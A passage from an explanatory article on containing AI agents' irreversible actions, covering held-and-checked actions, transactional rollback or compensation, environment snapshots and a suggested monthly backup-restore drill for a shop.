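Another approach is to hold an agent's irreversible actions and check them before they take effect, as the software in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating a whole task as one unit. If the result meets the required conditions, the changes become final. Otherwise, the system reverses them or compensates for them, for example by refunding a payment.

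Both ideas resemble a Terraform plan, but they can cover a sequence of actions across several services. Their main difficulty is anything outside the system's control. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, also considers changes to outside services the hardest part of the problem. It reports that one system raised the rate of correct recovery from 8% to 100% by saving the agent's working environment at the right moments, but restoring a saved environment can't recall an email or take back data that someone has downloaded.

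Another survey, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), finds that the evidence for reliability practices in agent applications, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, so a team that wants to rely on undo has to test it on its own infrastructure. Once a month, the shop's engineers could restore the latest backup in a separate account, count the orders and place a trial order. They should also time the process so that they know before the next sale how long a deleted database would keep the shop closed.
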